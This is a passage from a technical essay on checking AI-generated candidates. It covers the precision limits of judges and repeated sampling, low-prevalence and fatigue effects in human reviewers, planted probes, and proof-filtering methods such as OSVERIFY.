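The unit tests had fixed error rates, but when a judge gives scores, we can raise the passing score, which lowers both $t$ and $f$. Plotting $t$ against $f$ for every possible passing score gives the judge's *ROC curve*.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this curve and the base rate $p$ fully determine how accurate the accepted answers to a question will be. A stricter passing score usually raises precision, but the average number of attempts, $1/s$, rises too. As the passing score approaches its maximum, precision approaches

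$$\frac{rp}{rp+1-p},$$

where $r$ is the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end. It measures how many times likelier a good candidate is than a bad one to get a top score. If 1% of candidates are good, $r$ must be at least 99 for half of the accepted ones to be good.

In the bell-curve model of signal detection theory, $r$ has no upper limit, so a strict enough checker can reach any precision, but stricter checking requires more inspections per acceptance. Suppose a checker has a sensitivity $d'$ of 2 and 1% of candidates are good. If half of the good candidates meet the checker's criterion, precision is 18% and each acceptance takes about 36 inspections. If the criterion is stricter and only 16% of them meet it, precision rises to 54%, but each acceptance takes about 340 inspections. If some bad candidates look flawless even to the strictest checker, $r$ has an upper limit, which keeps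 precision below 100%.

Picking the highest-scoring candidate from a large batch has the same ceiling. Dorner and colleagues also show that the ceiling can't be predicted from results with a few attempts, because those results depend mostly on the lenient end of the curve. In their experiments, a small model answered school mathematics questions and one of two larger models judged the answers. Accuracy was the same with either judge when the system made few attempts per question, but differed as it made more. A trial with three attempts per task may therefore be a poor guide to results with fifty.

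Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse the same rule and calculate how far it falls short of always returning a good answer. When nothing limits how far the accepted answers may differ from the model's usual output, their result can be rearranged as

$$\text{precision}-p=\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{tp+f(1-p)}.$$

The left side is the gain over accepting the first candidate without checking it. There is no gain unless the judge accepts good candidates more often than bad ones. For the hard tasks in the table, the gain is only 7 percentage points, even though the judge is nine times more likely to accept a good candidate than a bad one.

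### Small and large budgets

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, October 2026) applies the formula for good acceptances to workloads in which $p$, $t$ and $f$ vary from task to task. It proves that the success rate after $n$ attempts is at most $n$ times the average $f$ below the rate for a judge with the same $t$ and no false acceptances. False acceptances therefore lower the success rate only slightly when $f$ is small and there are few attempts.

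After three attempts at the hard tasks in the table, a checker who never accepted a bad candidate would have found a good one on 2.7% of them, compared with 2.4% for the actual checker. After fifty attempts, the figures are 36% and 8%. The actual checker has usually accepted a bad candidate long before a good one appears.

Success in this formula never falls as n grows, because the formula counts good results but not the harm from bad ones. It levels off at the ceiling, but subtracting a loss for each bad acceptance produces the decline shown in the table.

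Iyengar uses the formula to choose the number of attempts and the strictness of the judge from a small set of tasks with known answers. In one test, a coding agent tried to fix real software issues and a language model judged its patches. When the agent made only one attempt, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. The method therefore used no judge for one attempt, a lenient judge for two and a stricter one for four or more. It does not account for the harm a bad patch can do. If that harm is great enough, a strict judge can be worth using even for a single attempt.

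### Ways past the ceiling

An exact verifier has an $f$ of zero, so it imposes no ceiling. Every candidate that passes is correct, and wrongly rejecting a good one only means making another attempt. Stroebl and colleagues' main example is programs that check formal proofs. However, $f$ is zero only for the statement that the program checks, so if someone has formalised the problem wrongly, every retry is an attempt to prove the same wrong statement.

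Another way to raise precision is to use a better generator. The formula for precision can be rewritten as

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f},$$

so doubling the odds that a candidate is good helps as much as halving the false acceptance rate. Raising $p$ from 1% to 10% on the hard tasks would lift precision from 8% to 50%.

But a stronger generator can also raise $f$. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have lower precision, because stronger models also make fewer errors. Suppose that the tests accept every correct program, and that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. Precision is then 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. On a harder task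 where the strong model is also right only 10% of the time, its precision would be 26% at the same $f$. A checker who moves to a better model should therefore measure $f$ again, especially on the tasks that the new model finds hard.

One can also improve the generator on the task at hand. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) had a model write practice problems related to a difficult programming problem and train on them before attempting it. They checked the practice solutions by running code, so the method needed no judge for the original problem. They compared it with ordinary retrying, using judges that ranged from rejecting no wrong programs to rejecting all of them. Self-training did better with every judge, and its lead over the best alternative grew as the judges got weaker. With no judge, it raised the share of correct answers by 35 percentage points.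 It did not help when the model almost never solved the original problem before the training.

The checker can also skip hard tasks. In the table's example, a checker who could recognise the hard tasks would skip them and keep trying on the easy ones. Precision would be 90%, and net value would be 0.40 per task, up from 0.229 with the best single limit for all tasks. Without difficulty labels, the checker has to judge difficulty from rejections. After three rejections, the chance that a task is easy has fallen from 50% to 15%, so a limit on attempts is a crude way to skip hard tasks.

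Recognising hopeless tasks in advance takes good information. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) divided a fixed number of attempts among many problems. On the hardest set, a small model solved 14% of the problems when the attempts rotated among those still unsolved, and 27% when a related model's past success rates on the same problems guided the allocation. When strong AI models judged difficulty from the problem text, the gain was at most 1.7 points.

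Even with the better information, the gain almost disappeared when the judge accepted 5% of wrong answers ($f$ = 5%), although it could reject 20% of correct answers with little effect. At that value of $f$, a problem the model cannot solve has a 56% chance of ending with a wrong answer accepted if it gets 16 attempts. Learned judges did badly on hard questions. In one test on difficult science questions, with a judge set to accept 5% of wrong answers and an average budget of two attempts per question, the system accepted correct answers to 1.0% of the questions and wrong answers to 7.8%, so giving up early would have lost very few correct answers.

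### When a person misjudges similar candidates in the same way

The table's calculations assume that each bad candidate carries an independent 10% chance of a mistake. That may not hold when a person reads several candidates from one model. If five patches contain the same subtle flaw, a reviewer who misses it in the first will probably miss it in the others, and one who spots it will probably reject all five.

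In the extreme case, the checker accepts every bad candidate on 10% of tasks and none on the other 90%. The average false acceptance rate is still 10%, and everything else is as before.

| Maximum attempts per task | Net value with independent errors | Net value with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 0.335 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.436 |
| 50 | −0.015 | 0.562 |

Shared errors make it much safer to keep trying candidates until one passes. On most tasks, the checker can reject every bad candidate until a good one arrives. On the others, it usually accepts a bad candidate almost at once, so further attempts add little harm. Some automatic tests show roughly this pattern. In Iyengar's data from programming contests, the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few.

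The advantage depends on each new candidate having an independent chance of being good. If the new candidates are near-copies of the first, the checker gives the same verdict each time and net value stays at 0.155, however many there are. Iyengar lists near-duplicates among the things the formula leaves out.

Errors that checkers share are also harder to catch. Limiting attempts doesn't prevent a checker's mistake on the first candidate, and the same person will probably repeat it on a second reading. Asking other judges may not help either if they miss the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine, drawn at random with repeats allowed, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On difficult science questions, where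 the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points. These experiments used only AI judges, but people with similar training may well share blind spots.

A reviewer's error rate may also change during the search for reasons other than rarity and fatigue. A reviewer who finds a flaw in one patch can look for it in the next, which lowers $f$. But a faulty change that keeps recurring may start to look right, which raises $f$. Precision then depends on how many candidates the reviewer has read. For example, if 10% of candidates are good and this familiarity raises $f$ from 10% to 20%, precision falls from 50% to 33%.

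Similar candidates also make rejections less informative. Bae points out that modeling correlated attempts as independent leads to too much confidence after each failure. A reviewer deciding when to give up should therefore count how many different approaches have failed, not just how many patches.

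## How rarity and fatigue change what checkers accept

The calculations so far have mostly used a fixed true acceptance rate $t$ and false acceptance rate $f$, whatever the base rate, but real checkers' rates change. People who seldom find what they are looking for come to demand more evidence before they report it, and their decisions can also drift over a long session. Whether this lowers the quality of what they accept depends on whether good candidates or flaws are rare, and on which kind of mistake does more harm.

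### The best criterion for a given base rate

Part of this strictness is sound reasoning. By the break-even rule, a checker should accept a candidate when the odds that it is good exceed $L/B$, the loss from a bad acceptance divided by the benefit of a good one. Before the inspection, those odds are $p/(1-p)$. In the bell-curve model, bad candidates give evidence centred on 0 and good ones give evidence centred on $d'$. Evidence of strength $x$ multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two curves' heights at $x$, which is $e^{d'x-d'^2/2}$. Setting the new odds equal to $L/B$ and solving for $x$ gives the ideal criterion:

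$$x^*=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{L}{B}\right).$$

If half the candidates are good and the stakes are equal, the logarithm is zero and the criterion lies halfway between the two curves. The criterion rises as good candidates become rarer. The table shows the results for a checker with $d'=2$.

| Base rate | $B/L$ | Good candidates accepted | Bad candidates accepted | Precision |
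|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 1 | 46% | 1.8% | 74% |
| 2% | 1 | 17% | 0.16% | 69% |
| 2% | 10 | 58% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 2% | 49 | 84% | 16% | 10% |

At a base rate of 2% and equal stakes, an ideal checker rejects five out of six good candidates but still makes fewer errors than the alternatives. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 are good, and the ideal checker rejects about 17 of them and accepts about two bad ones. A checker who kept the criterion from the first row would accept 13 of those 17, but would also accept about 155 bad candidates. Rejecting all 1,000 unread would produce 20 errors, only slightly more than the ideal checker makes.

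A checker who accepts only a small share of the good candidates is therefore not necessarily careless. The low rate is a fault when accepting a good candidate does much more good than accepting a bad one does harm. In the last row, the benefit is 49 times the harm, so the checker should be as lenient as if half the pool were good, even though nine in ten acceptances will be wrong. This leniency could suit a first reader of proofs who only decides which ones an expert sees next.

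### The low-prevalence effect

In search experiments, people look for a *target*, and its *prevalence* is the share of trials that contain one. Wolfe and colleagues published the best-known result in 2005. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (recounted in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

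Suppose a person misses 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and raises false alarms on 7% of the other trials, which implies a $d'$ of about 2.95. If misses and false alarms were equally harmful, an ideal observer with that $d'$ would miss 53% of targets at 1% prevalence. On these assumptions, people shifted their criterion in the right direction, but their misses rose only about half as much as an ideal observer's would. In airports and hospitals, however, a missed weapon or cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

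Training doesn't remove the effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which radiologists read 100 mammogram cases, half of them with cancer. Over many months, Wolfe's group also slipped the same cases into the hospital's ordinary work, where only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. In ordinary work, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double their rate when half the cases had cancer. Wolfe suggests that rarity might explain half of the cancers missed in screening. His group found similar effects in people who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners.

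When targets are rare, people seem to want more evidence before they call an item a target, and they also seem to give up sooner on displays where they have found nothing. Giving up sooner matters for long candidates, because a reviewer who stops halfway through a patch can't see a fault in the other half, however little evidence they would need to flag it.

The best summary of the evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence of 1% to 30% with one of 40% to 60%. Participants used a much stricter criterion at low prevalence (Hedges' g = −1.80, a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations). The change in sensitivity was small and could easily be due to chance (g = 0.13). Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

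The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, which can happen when researchers publish striking results but not weak ones. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. They still expect almost any new search experiment to find a shift in the same direction.

### When people lower their standard instead

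Telling people after every trial whether they were right makes the criterion shift larger, by about one standard deviation in the same meta-analysis. When targets are rare, the feedback is usually that the person was right to say no, and after hundreds of such trials they learn to expect no target.

Without feedback, the drift can reverse. Levari and colleagues had people sort items that varied by degree into categories, one at a time. As examples of one category became rare, people began to include items in it that they would earlier have left out. Psychologists call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. Lyu and colleagues then showed that people doing such tasks widened the rare category without feedback but narrowed it when given feedback.

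The reversal is less dependable in visual search. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which removing feedback eliminated the strict bias but didn't produce a clear lenient one. Judging whether a proof is interesting or a design is elegant may be more like sorting by degree than like visual search, because no sharp line separates good from bad. A checker who reads weak designs all day without feedback might start to accept mediocre ones. A reviewer who sees few serious bugs might start to object to trivial style issues.

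At work, checkers get feedback on only some of their decisions. A maintainer who accepts a faulty patch may get a bug report months later, while one who rejects a good patch will probably never learn of the mistake. Laboratory experiments with feedback on every trial may therefore exaggerate how strict people become at work, as Caruso and colleagues warn.

### Rare discoveries and rare flaws

The low-prevalence effect pushes people towards whichever answer is usually right. In a poor pool that answer is "reject", so checkers turn down some good candidates. Of the 200 Erdős answers that people graded, only 13 were correct solutions to the intended problem, so a grader could easily have got into the habit of rejecting. Wrong rejections are hard to notice because nobody normally rereads rejected answers. But strictness also keeps out bad candidates, so if checkers become stricter when good candidates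 are rare, the earlier formulas with a fixed $f$ exaggerate how far precision falls.

When most candidates in a pool are good, the usual answer is "accept" and flaws are the rare target. About 78% of the patches that six coding agents submitted for SWE-bench Verified worked, and the share may be higher in a pool that has passed through a good filter. In such pools the low-prevalence effect raises $f$, because checkers become stricter about what counts as a flaw and so falsely accept more flawed candidates.

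This has raised the worry that better AI systems and filters could backfire by making the people who check their output less vigilant. Wolfe's figures allow a rough test. If half the items are flawed and people miss 7% of the flaws, 3.5% of all items are flawed and get through. If 1% are flawed and people miss 30%, the figure is 0.3%. It would have been 0.07% if the miss rate had stayed at 7%, so the higher miss rate reduces the improvement from fiftyfold to about twelvefold but does not reverse it. Once fewer than 3.5% of items are flawed, even a person who accepted everything unread would let through fewer flaws than a person checking items when half were flawed.

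A small improvement in the filter, by contrast, can let more flaws through. For an ideal checker with $d'=2$ who treats both kinds of error as equally bad, cutting the share of flawed candidates from 50% to 35% raises the flaws that slip through from 7.9% to 8.6% of all candidates. The checker is right to accept more readily, because wrongful rejections fall by more and total errors drop from 15.9% to 14.8%. But an organisation that counts only the bugs it ships would see a slightly worse result.

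What suffers most is the value of the check. With half the items flawed and 7% of flaws missed, a person catches a flaw about every second inspection. With 1% flawed and 30% missed, each catch takes about 143 inspections. Unless a flaw does great harm, that time may be better spent elsewhere. (These figures assume that the flaws themselves stay equally hard to see, though a filter tends to remove the obvious ones.)

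### People checking AI output

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested the same worry with simulated AI output. People looked for a T among shapes that were nearly Ts. In most images that contained a T, a blue box marked it. The boxes represented the AI's answers, which the researchers set to be right on 50% to 95% of images. They told people that the boxes could be wrong.

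Help of any quality raised overall accuracy. People got 80% of images right unaided, 87% with a system that was right half the time and 97% with one that was right 95% of the time. But when the system left a T unmarked, people were less likely to find it than those working unaided, who found about 74% of the Ts. The table shows the results for unmarked Ts at three levels of AI accuracy.

| AI accuracy | Images with an unmarked T | Share of those that people caught | Missed by both, as a share of all images |
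|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 66% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 6.7% | 67% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 52% | 1.6% |

As with Wolfe's figures, people caught a smaller share of the errors when the system was most accurate, but fewer errors got past both the system and the person. The 52% figure is imprecise because each person saw only four such images. Complacency was clearer when the system drew a box around a shape that wasn't a T. People only had to look inside the box to spot this error, but they did so less reliably with the 95% system than with the 50% one.

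These participants came from a pool of online workers with strong records. In three later experiments with less strictly screened workers, people caught only 19% to 51% of the unmarked Ts, and AI accuracy had a less consistent effect. A mixture of errors seemed to help people check. With a 90% accurate system, people caught 89% of the wrong boxes when two thirds of the system's errors were wrong boxes, but 50% when only one third were. Frequent obvious mistakes may remind people to keep checking, so a filter that removes all of them could remove that reminder.

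The wording of the instructions mattered. Warning people to watch for missed targets did little. Telling them that the most important thing was to classify the target-free images correctly worked better. With the 70% system, they caught 51% of unmarked Ts, against 28% for people told that all images were equally important. The instruction probably drew their attention back to the images without boxes, where the missed targets were. A reviewer may similarly do better if told to confirm that each unflagged file is sound than if given a general warning about AI mistakes.

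People also follow wrong suggestions when they have reason for doubt. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's top two answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The model was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions, so the rarity of errors can't explain why participants followed its wrong suggestions.

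### Decline over a session

When people detect less the longer they work at a task, psychologists call it the *vigilance decrement*. Radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes. Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two places instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Such results led to rules about breaks, for instance every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners.

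Unlike the jump of a clock hand, which a watcher has one chance to notice, a mammogram or a patch stays on the screen until the checker decides, and the evidence from real screening is quite different. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 experts. The experts' rate of finding cancer did not fall over as many as 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, which meant fewer false alarms, and the time they spent on each case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

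The data came from a randomised trial of reading order. Its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes how two readers examine every woman's mammograms, usually in batches of 30 to 50 and in the same order. If both tire towards the end, the same women get two tired readers. The trial reversed the order for one reader, which made no difference to cancer detection. In the later analysis, recall rates fell through the session for both readers even though they read the cases in opposite orders, so the fall didn't come from easier cases at the end.

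Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that the readers' criterion became stricter while their sensitivity stayed the same. Readers can become stricter without missing more cancers if they begin by recalling many women with only faint signs of cancer. But in Norwegian screening data on 610,104 women, detected cancers fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. A similar shift would make a reviewer looking for rare flaws in AI-written patches increasingly reluctant to object. Whether the reviewer dropped only petty objections or serious ones too would depend on how readily they had objected at the start.

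In these data, readers recalled more women again after a break but did not find more cancers. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier analysis of more than 170,000 cases, also found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. At an airport, screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes and choose their own breaks detected simulated threats as well as those limited to 20 minutes. These results give little support for forcing breaks on people who set their own pace. But most mammogram readings took well under two minutes, and someone who spends three hours on one proof may tire in ways that these studies could not detect.

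### Planting known targets

If people miss targets because they expect none, one remedy is to give them more to find. Becker and colleagues did this with *probe trials*, extra displays that always contain a target and are followed by feedback. They scattered the probes among ordinary trials in which students searched for a T among Ls, or for either a T or an O. In all four experiments, students found more of the real rare targets when probes were added, and false alarms stayed very low. In the last experiment, the share found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, but students had to search a third more displays, because 50 probes were added for every 150 real ones.

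The benefit didn't extend to targets that looked different from those in the probes. When every probe contained a T, people got no better at finding an O. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at items that resembled the most common target in the probes. Probes without feedback still helped people find the target planted most often, but Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback because a person who misses a probe otherwise learns nothing from it.

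A team could plant known bugs among AI-written patches in the same way. The limited transfer suggests that planting off-by-one errors would train reviewers to find those errors, but might not help them catch a patch that solves the wrong problem. Where good candidates are rare, the team could plant known good ones instead.

Airports already have such a system, called *threat image projection*, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Becker and colleagues report that detection rose at airports that adopted it and that screeners found the work more engaging. Detailed performance data are secret, but in one undercover exercise screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives.

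Planted targets can also just make people say yes more often. In simulated breast screening, Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared having two people read every image with using the same amount of labour to have one person read each image and also do *catch trials*, images with a planted target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people probably found more of the real targets with catch trials, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and people were no better at telling images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

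These results may differ from Becker's because the judgements differ in difficulty. An L is easy to tell from a T after a proper look, so searching harder causes few false alarms. When good and bad candidates look alike, as with subtle proofs, pushing checkers to report more flaws will also produce more false reports. The push is still worthwhile where missing a flaw does much more harm than taking a second look.

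### Second readers and separate thresholds

A second reader is a weaker safeguard when flaws are rare, because rarity biases both readers in the same direction. If two readers each missed 30% of flaws independently, and either could stop a candidate, only 9% of flaws would get through. But Chen and Howe report that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. Other researchers have found that double reading does reduce misses, and reviews give conflicting accounts of what the 2007 experiments by Wolfe's group showed.

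The rule for combining opinions matters as much as the number of readers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examined the judgements of students who looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking a majority vote made misses more common, especially in larger groups, because when each member is wrong slightly more than half the time, the majority is wrong even more often. When 25% or 50% of the cells were cancerous, voting reduced both misses and false alarms. A team that worries about rare flaws should let one well-founded objection stop a patch, and accept the extra false alarms.

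Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. A fifth of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in practice images with known answers and feedback, and varied the share of these that showed cancer. People missed fewer of the cancer cases among the images to be labelled when 50% of the practice images showed cancer than when 20% did. They also missed fewer when they reported a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers then used people's answers on the practice images to measure how far they underestimated rare cases, and corrected the reported probabilities accordingly, which brought a substantial further improvement.

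Probabilities suit the checking of AI candidates well because they separate judging the evidence from deciding what to accept. The reviewer estimates how likely a patch is to be sound, and the team applies a threshold based on the harm of accepting a bad patch and of rejecting a sound one. If the threshold turns out to be wrong, the team can change it without retraining reviewers or repeating the reviews.

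Many simpler remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues list making people wait before answering, showing half of the display at a time, filming them, and using an eye tracker to point out areas they had not looked at. Asking people to pick the most target-like item works only until they have to say yes or no. In Kunar and colleagues' experiments, falsely telling people that they were missing twice as many cancers as most others reduced misses, but false alarms rose and sensitivity did not change. Having people sign a pledge to do their best helped with letters but not with mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task did help with mammograms. Each condition had only 20 participants.

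Choosing the right people may be easier. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 students a set of short tests. Students who were more accurate when half the displays had a target also tended to be more accurate when a tenth did (a correlation of 0.67). Combined with measures of memory, attention, vigilance and introversion, accuracy on the common targets explained more than half of the differences between people in finding rare ones. A brief test with plenty of planted flaws might therefore identify good reviewers without the thousands of trials that a realistic test would need.

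### From images to code, proofs and prose

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who looked at pictures for seconds or minutes. The formula for the ideal criterion applies to any yes-or-no judgement, so people who check code or proofs have the same reason to become stricter about whatever is rare. The size of the human effect may differ, though, because someone searching for a T knows exactly what it looks like, while a proof reviewer has to work out what would count as an error at each step. None of the experiments described here varied how often patches or proofs were flawed, so the rise from 7% to 30% can't be assumed to hold for code review.

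The experiments on prose suggest that rarity may not be the main problem. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave 639 students an AI-written report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors, including invented citations, faulty logic and conclusions that the data contradicted. The students caught only 53.9% of the errors, even though there was about one every hundred words. Students who had spent four rounds of coursework finding and fixing the faults in whole AI drafts caught 61.2%. But students who had accepted or rejected individual AI edits in those rounds did no better than students who had worked without AI, so practice at approving small changes may be poor preparation for judging a whole candidate.

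The students' satisfaction with their own work was unrelated to how many errors they caught. A reviewer's feeling that a check went well is therefore weak evidence that it did.

Requiring written reasons has worked better than any other remedy tested on text. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for revising a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones. Those who also had to write their reasons accepted 41% of the flawed ones and 86% of the sound ones. If we treat each group as a single judge, $d'$ was about 0.5 without written reasons and 1.3 with them, so writing reasons seems to have made students better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more suspicious. Many of the reasons were superficial, and students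 often lacked the knowledge needed to recognize the flawed suggestions they still accepted.

Half of those suggestions were flawed, so the experiment can't show whether written reasons would keep working when flaws are rare and the justifications become repetitive. A team could test this by planting known flaws, but it would have to keep them rare. If 1% of suggestions contained planted flaws, 50 flaws would require 5,000 reviews, and an observed miss rate of 30% would still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

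## Filtering candidates before a person sees them

Planted flaws and written reasons can help a checker who faces a long queue of bad candidates, but a filter can shorten the queue. A bad candidate that gets through the filter takes up a person's time, but the person may still reject it. If the filter discards a good candidate, that candidate is usually lost, because nobody reads the discards. Nie and colleagues therefore propose *one-sided verification*: rejecting as many bad candidates as possible while losing at most a set share of the good ones, such as 5%. In the notation used so far, a 5% limit means keeping $t$ at 0.95 or above while making $f$ as small as possible.

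### Why accuracy is the wrong target

Accuracy, the share of candidates that a filter classifies correctly, is misleading when good candidates are rare. Suppose 10 candidates in 1,000 are good. A filter that rejects everything is 99% accurate but finds none of them. A filter that passes 95% of good candidates and 3% of bad ones ($t=0.95$, $f=0.03$) is only 97% accurate, but it leaves a person about 39 candidates to read, nine or ten of them good.

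Another common measure, *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen good candidate gets a better score than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare good candidates are, but it averages over every possible passing score, including scores so strict that half the good candidates would fail. So two filters with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the passing score someone would actually use.

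A language model judges a proof with a yes or a no, which leaves no passing score to adjust. The usual way to create a score is to ask the model many times and count the votes for rejection, but adding votes helps only up to a point. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes from 16 to 64, the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected no more of the bad proofs at the same 5% limit. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a proof, but they don't make its judgements more accurate. Rejecting a proof on a single adverse vote would discard too many good proofs. If each judgement has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good proof, 16 judgements will include at least one rejection for 56% of good proofs.

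### Searching for errors one at a time

Nie and colleagues' own method, OSVERIFY, builds on the idea that checking a specific objection is easier than finding it. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the proof into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again unless it is too small to divide. Together with the whole proof, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. For each piece, a *proposer* lists possible errors and explains why each would invalidate the proof. It always sees the problem and the full proof as well.
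3. A *validator* takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error.
4. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any single error received. The filter rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold, which the user sets to keep the loss of good proofs within the limit.

The proposer can afford to be far too suspicious, because the validator throws out most of its false alarms.

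The table shows the share of bad proofs that would still reach a person when the filter is allowed to reject at most 5% of good ones. All the figures are for gpt-oss-120b. In the last column, the validator was also trained with reinforcement learning on about 1,700 proposed errors with known labels.

| Source of proofs | 16 votes on the whole proof | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
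| Putnam (undergraduate competition) | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify (competition-level) | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| First Proof (research) | 64% | 42% | 38% |

Compared with voting, OSVERIFY cut the number of bad proofs that people would have to review by 46% on average, and by 57% with the trained validator. Training did not help on Hard2Verify, where the validator already confirmed nearly all the real errors it was given. In the bad proofs that got through there, the proposer had never identified the fatal error.

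On the First Proof problems, AUROC rose from 0.68 when the model judged whole proofs to 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors. This supports the idea behind the method, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.90 measures how well the validator separates serious objections from harmless ones, as labeled by another AI model. A bad proof doesn't lower this score if nobody proposed its real error.

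These results come from deliberately weak models. A current model would probably filter these proofs much better. It is less clear whether it would match the results in the table on problems that are hard for it, since the candidates would then also come from models as strong as the filter.

The researchers also chose the table's thresholds using the same proofs they tested the filters on, which makes every method look better than it is. When they instead set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam proofs, OSVERIFY lost 2 of 50 valid proofs and rejected 45 of 58 invalid ones, so it still performed well. They did not run this test on the research problems, a set with only 35 valid proofs. A filter that loses one of 35 valid proofs could have a true loss rate of up to about 15%.

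### What still reaches the person

About 40% of bad research-level proofs still get through the filter, so if one candidate in ten is good, a person reads almost four bad proofs for each good one. The filter could pass on its unconfirmed objections as places to look, but that might draw attention away from the rest of the proof. Similarly, in experiments by Matzen and colleagues, boxes around some targets made people worse at finding the unmarked ones.

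Experts also accept invalid proofs. The PhD-level annotators of Hard2Verify marked 42 of its 200 proofs as valid, but Nie and colleagues found that five of those 42 proofs were invalid. One relied on the false claim that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across the large one.

When candidates are long, a filter's list of errors may matter more than its verdict. Using stronger models, OSVERIFY found a genuine mistake in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, but all the main conclusions still held after revision. Rejecting every paper with a confirmed mistake could have thrown away all 11 results.

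Filtering candidates with a weak model can be less accurate than taking the most common answer. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a model answered each multiple-choice question about a video eight times. At least one answer was right for 78.8% of the questions, and the most common answer was right for 58.9%. When a weak second model used the video to pick among the answers, accuracy fell to 51.8%. The strongest picker, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0%, still about 17 points below what perfect picking would have achieved. On another set of videos, a strong picker beat the most common answer by almost eight points, but it did slightly better still when it answered the questions without the candidates. In such a case, it makes more sense to drop the candidates and ask the stronger model directly.

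### When the filter and the checker miss the same errors

Suppose a filter accepts 10% of bad candidates, and a person checking alone would also accept 10%. Together they let through only 1%, provided the person is as good at spotting the errors that the filter missed as at spotting any others.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 100 are good, 100 are subtly bad and 800 are obviously bad. The checker accepts 90% of the good ones, 80% of the subtly bad ones and 1.25% of the obviously bad ones, so 90 of the 900 bad candidates, or 10%, are accepted. The table compares the results when the checker works alone with the results when each of three filters screens the candidates first.

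| Filter | Candidates read | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Independent errors | 185 | 86 | 9 | 90% |
| Same errors as the checker | 185 | 86 | 64 | 57% |
| Prefers polished candidates | 150 | 54 | 72 | 43% |

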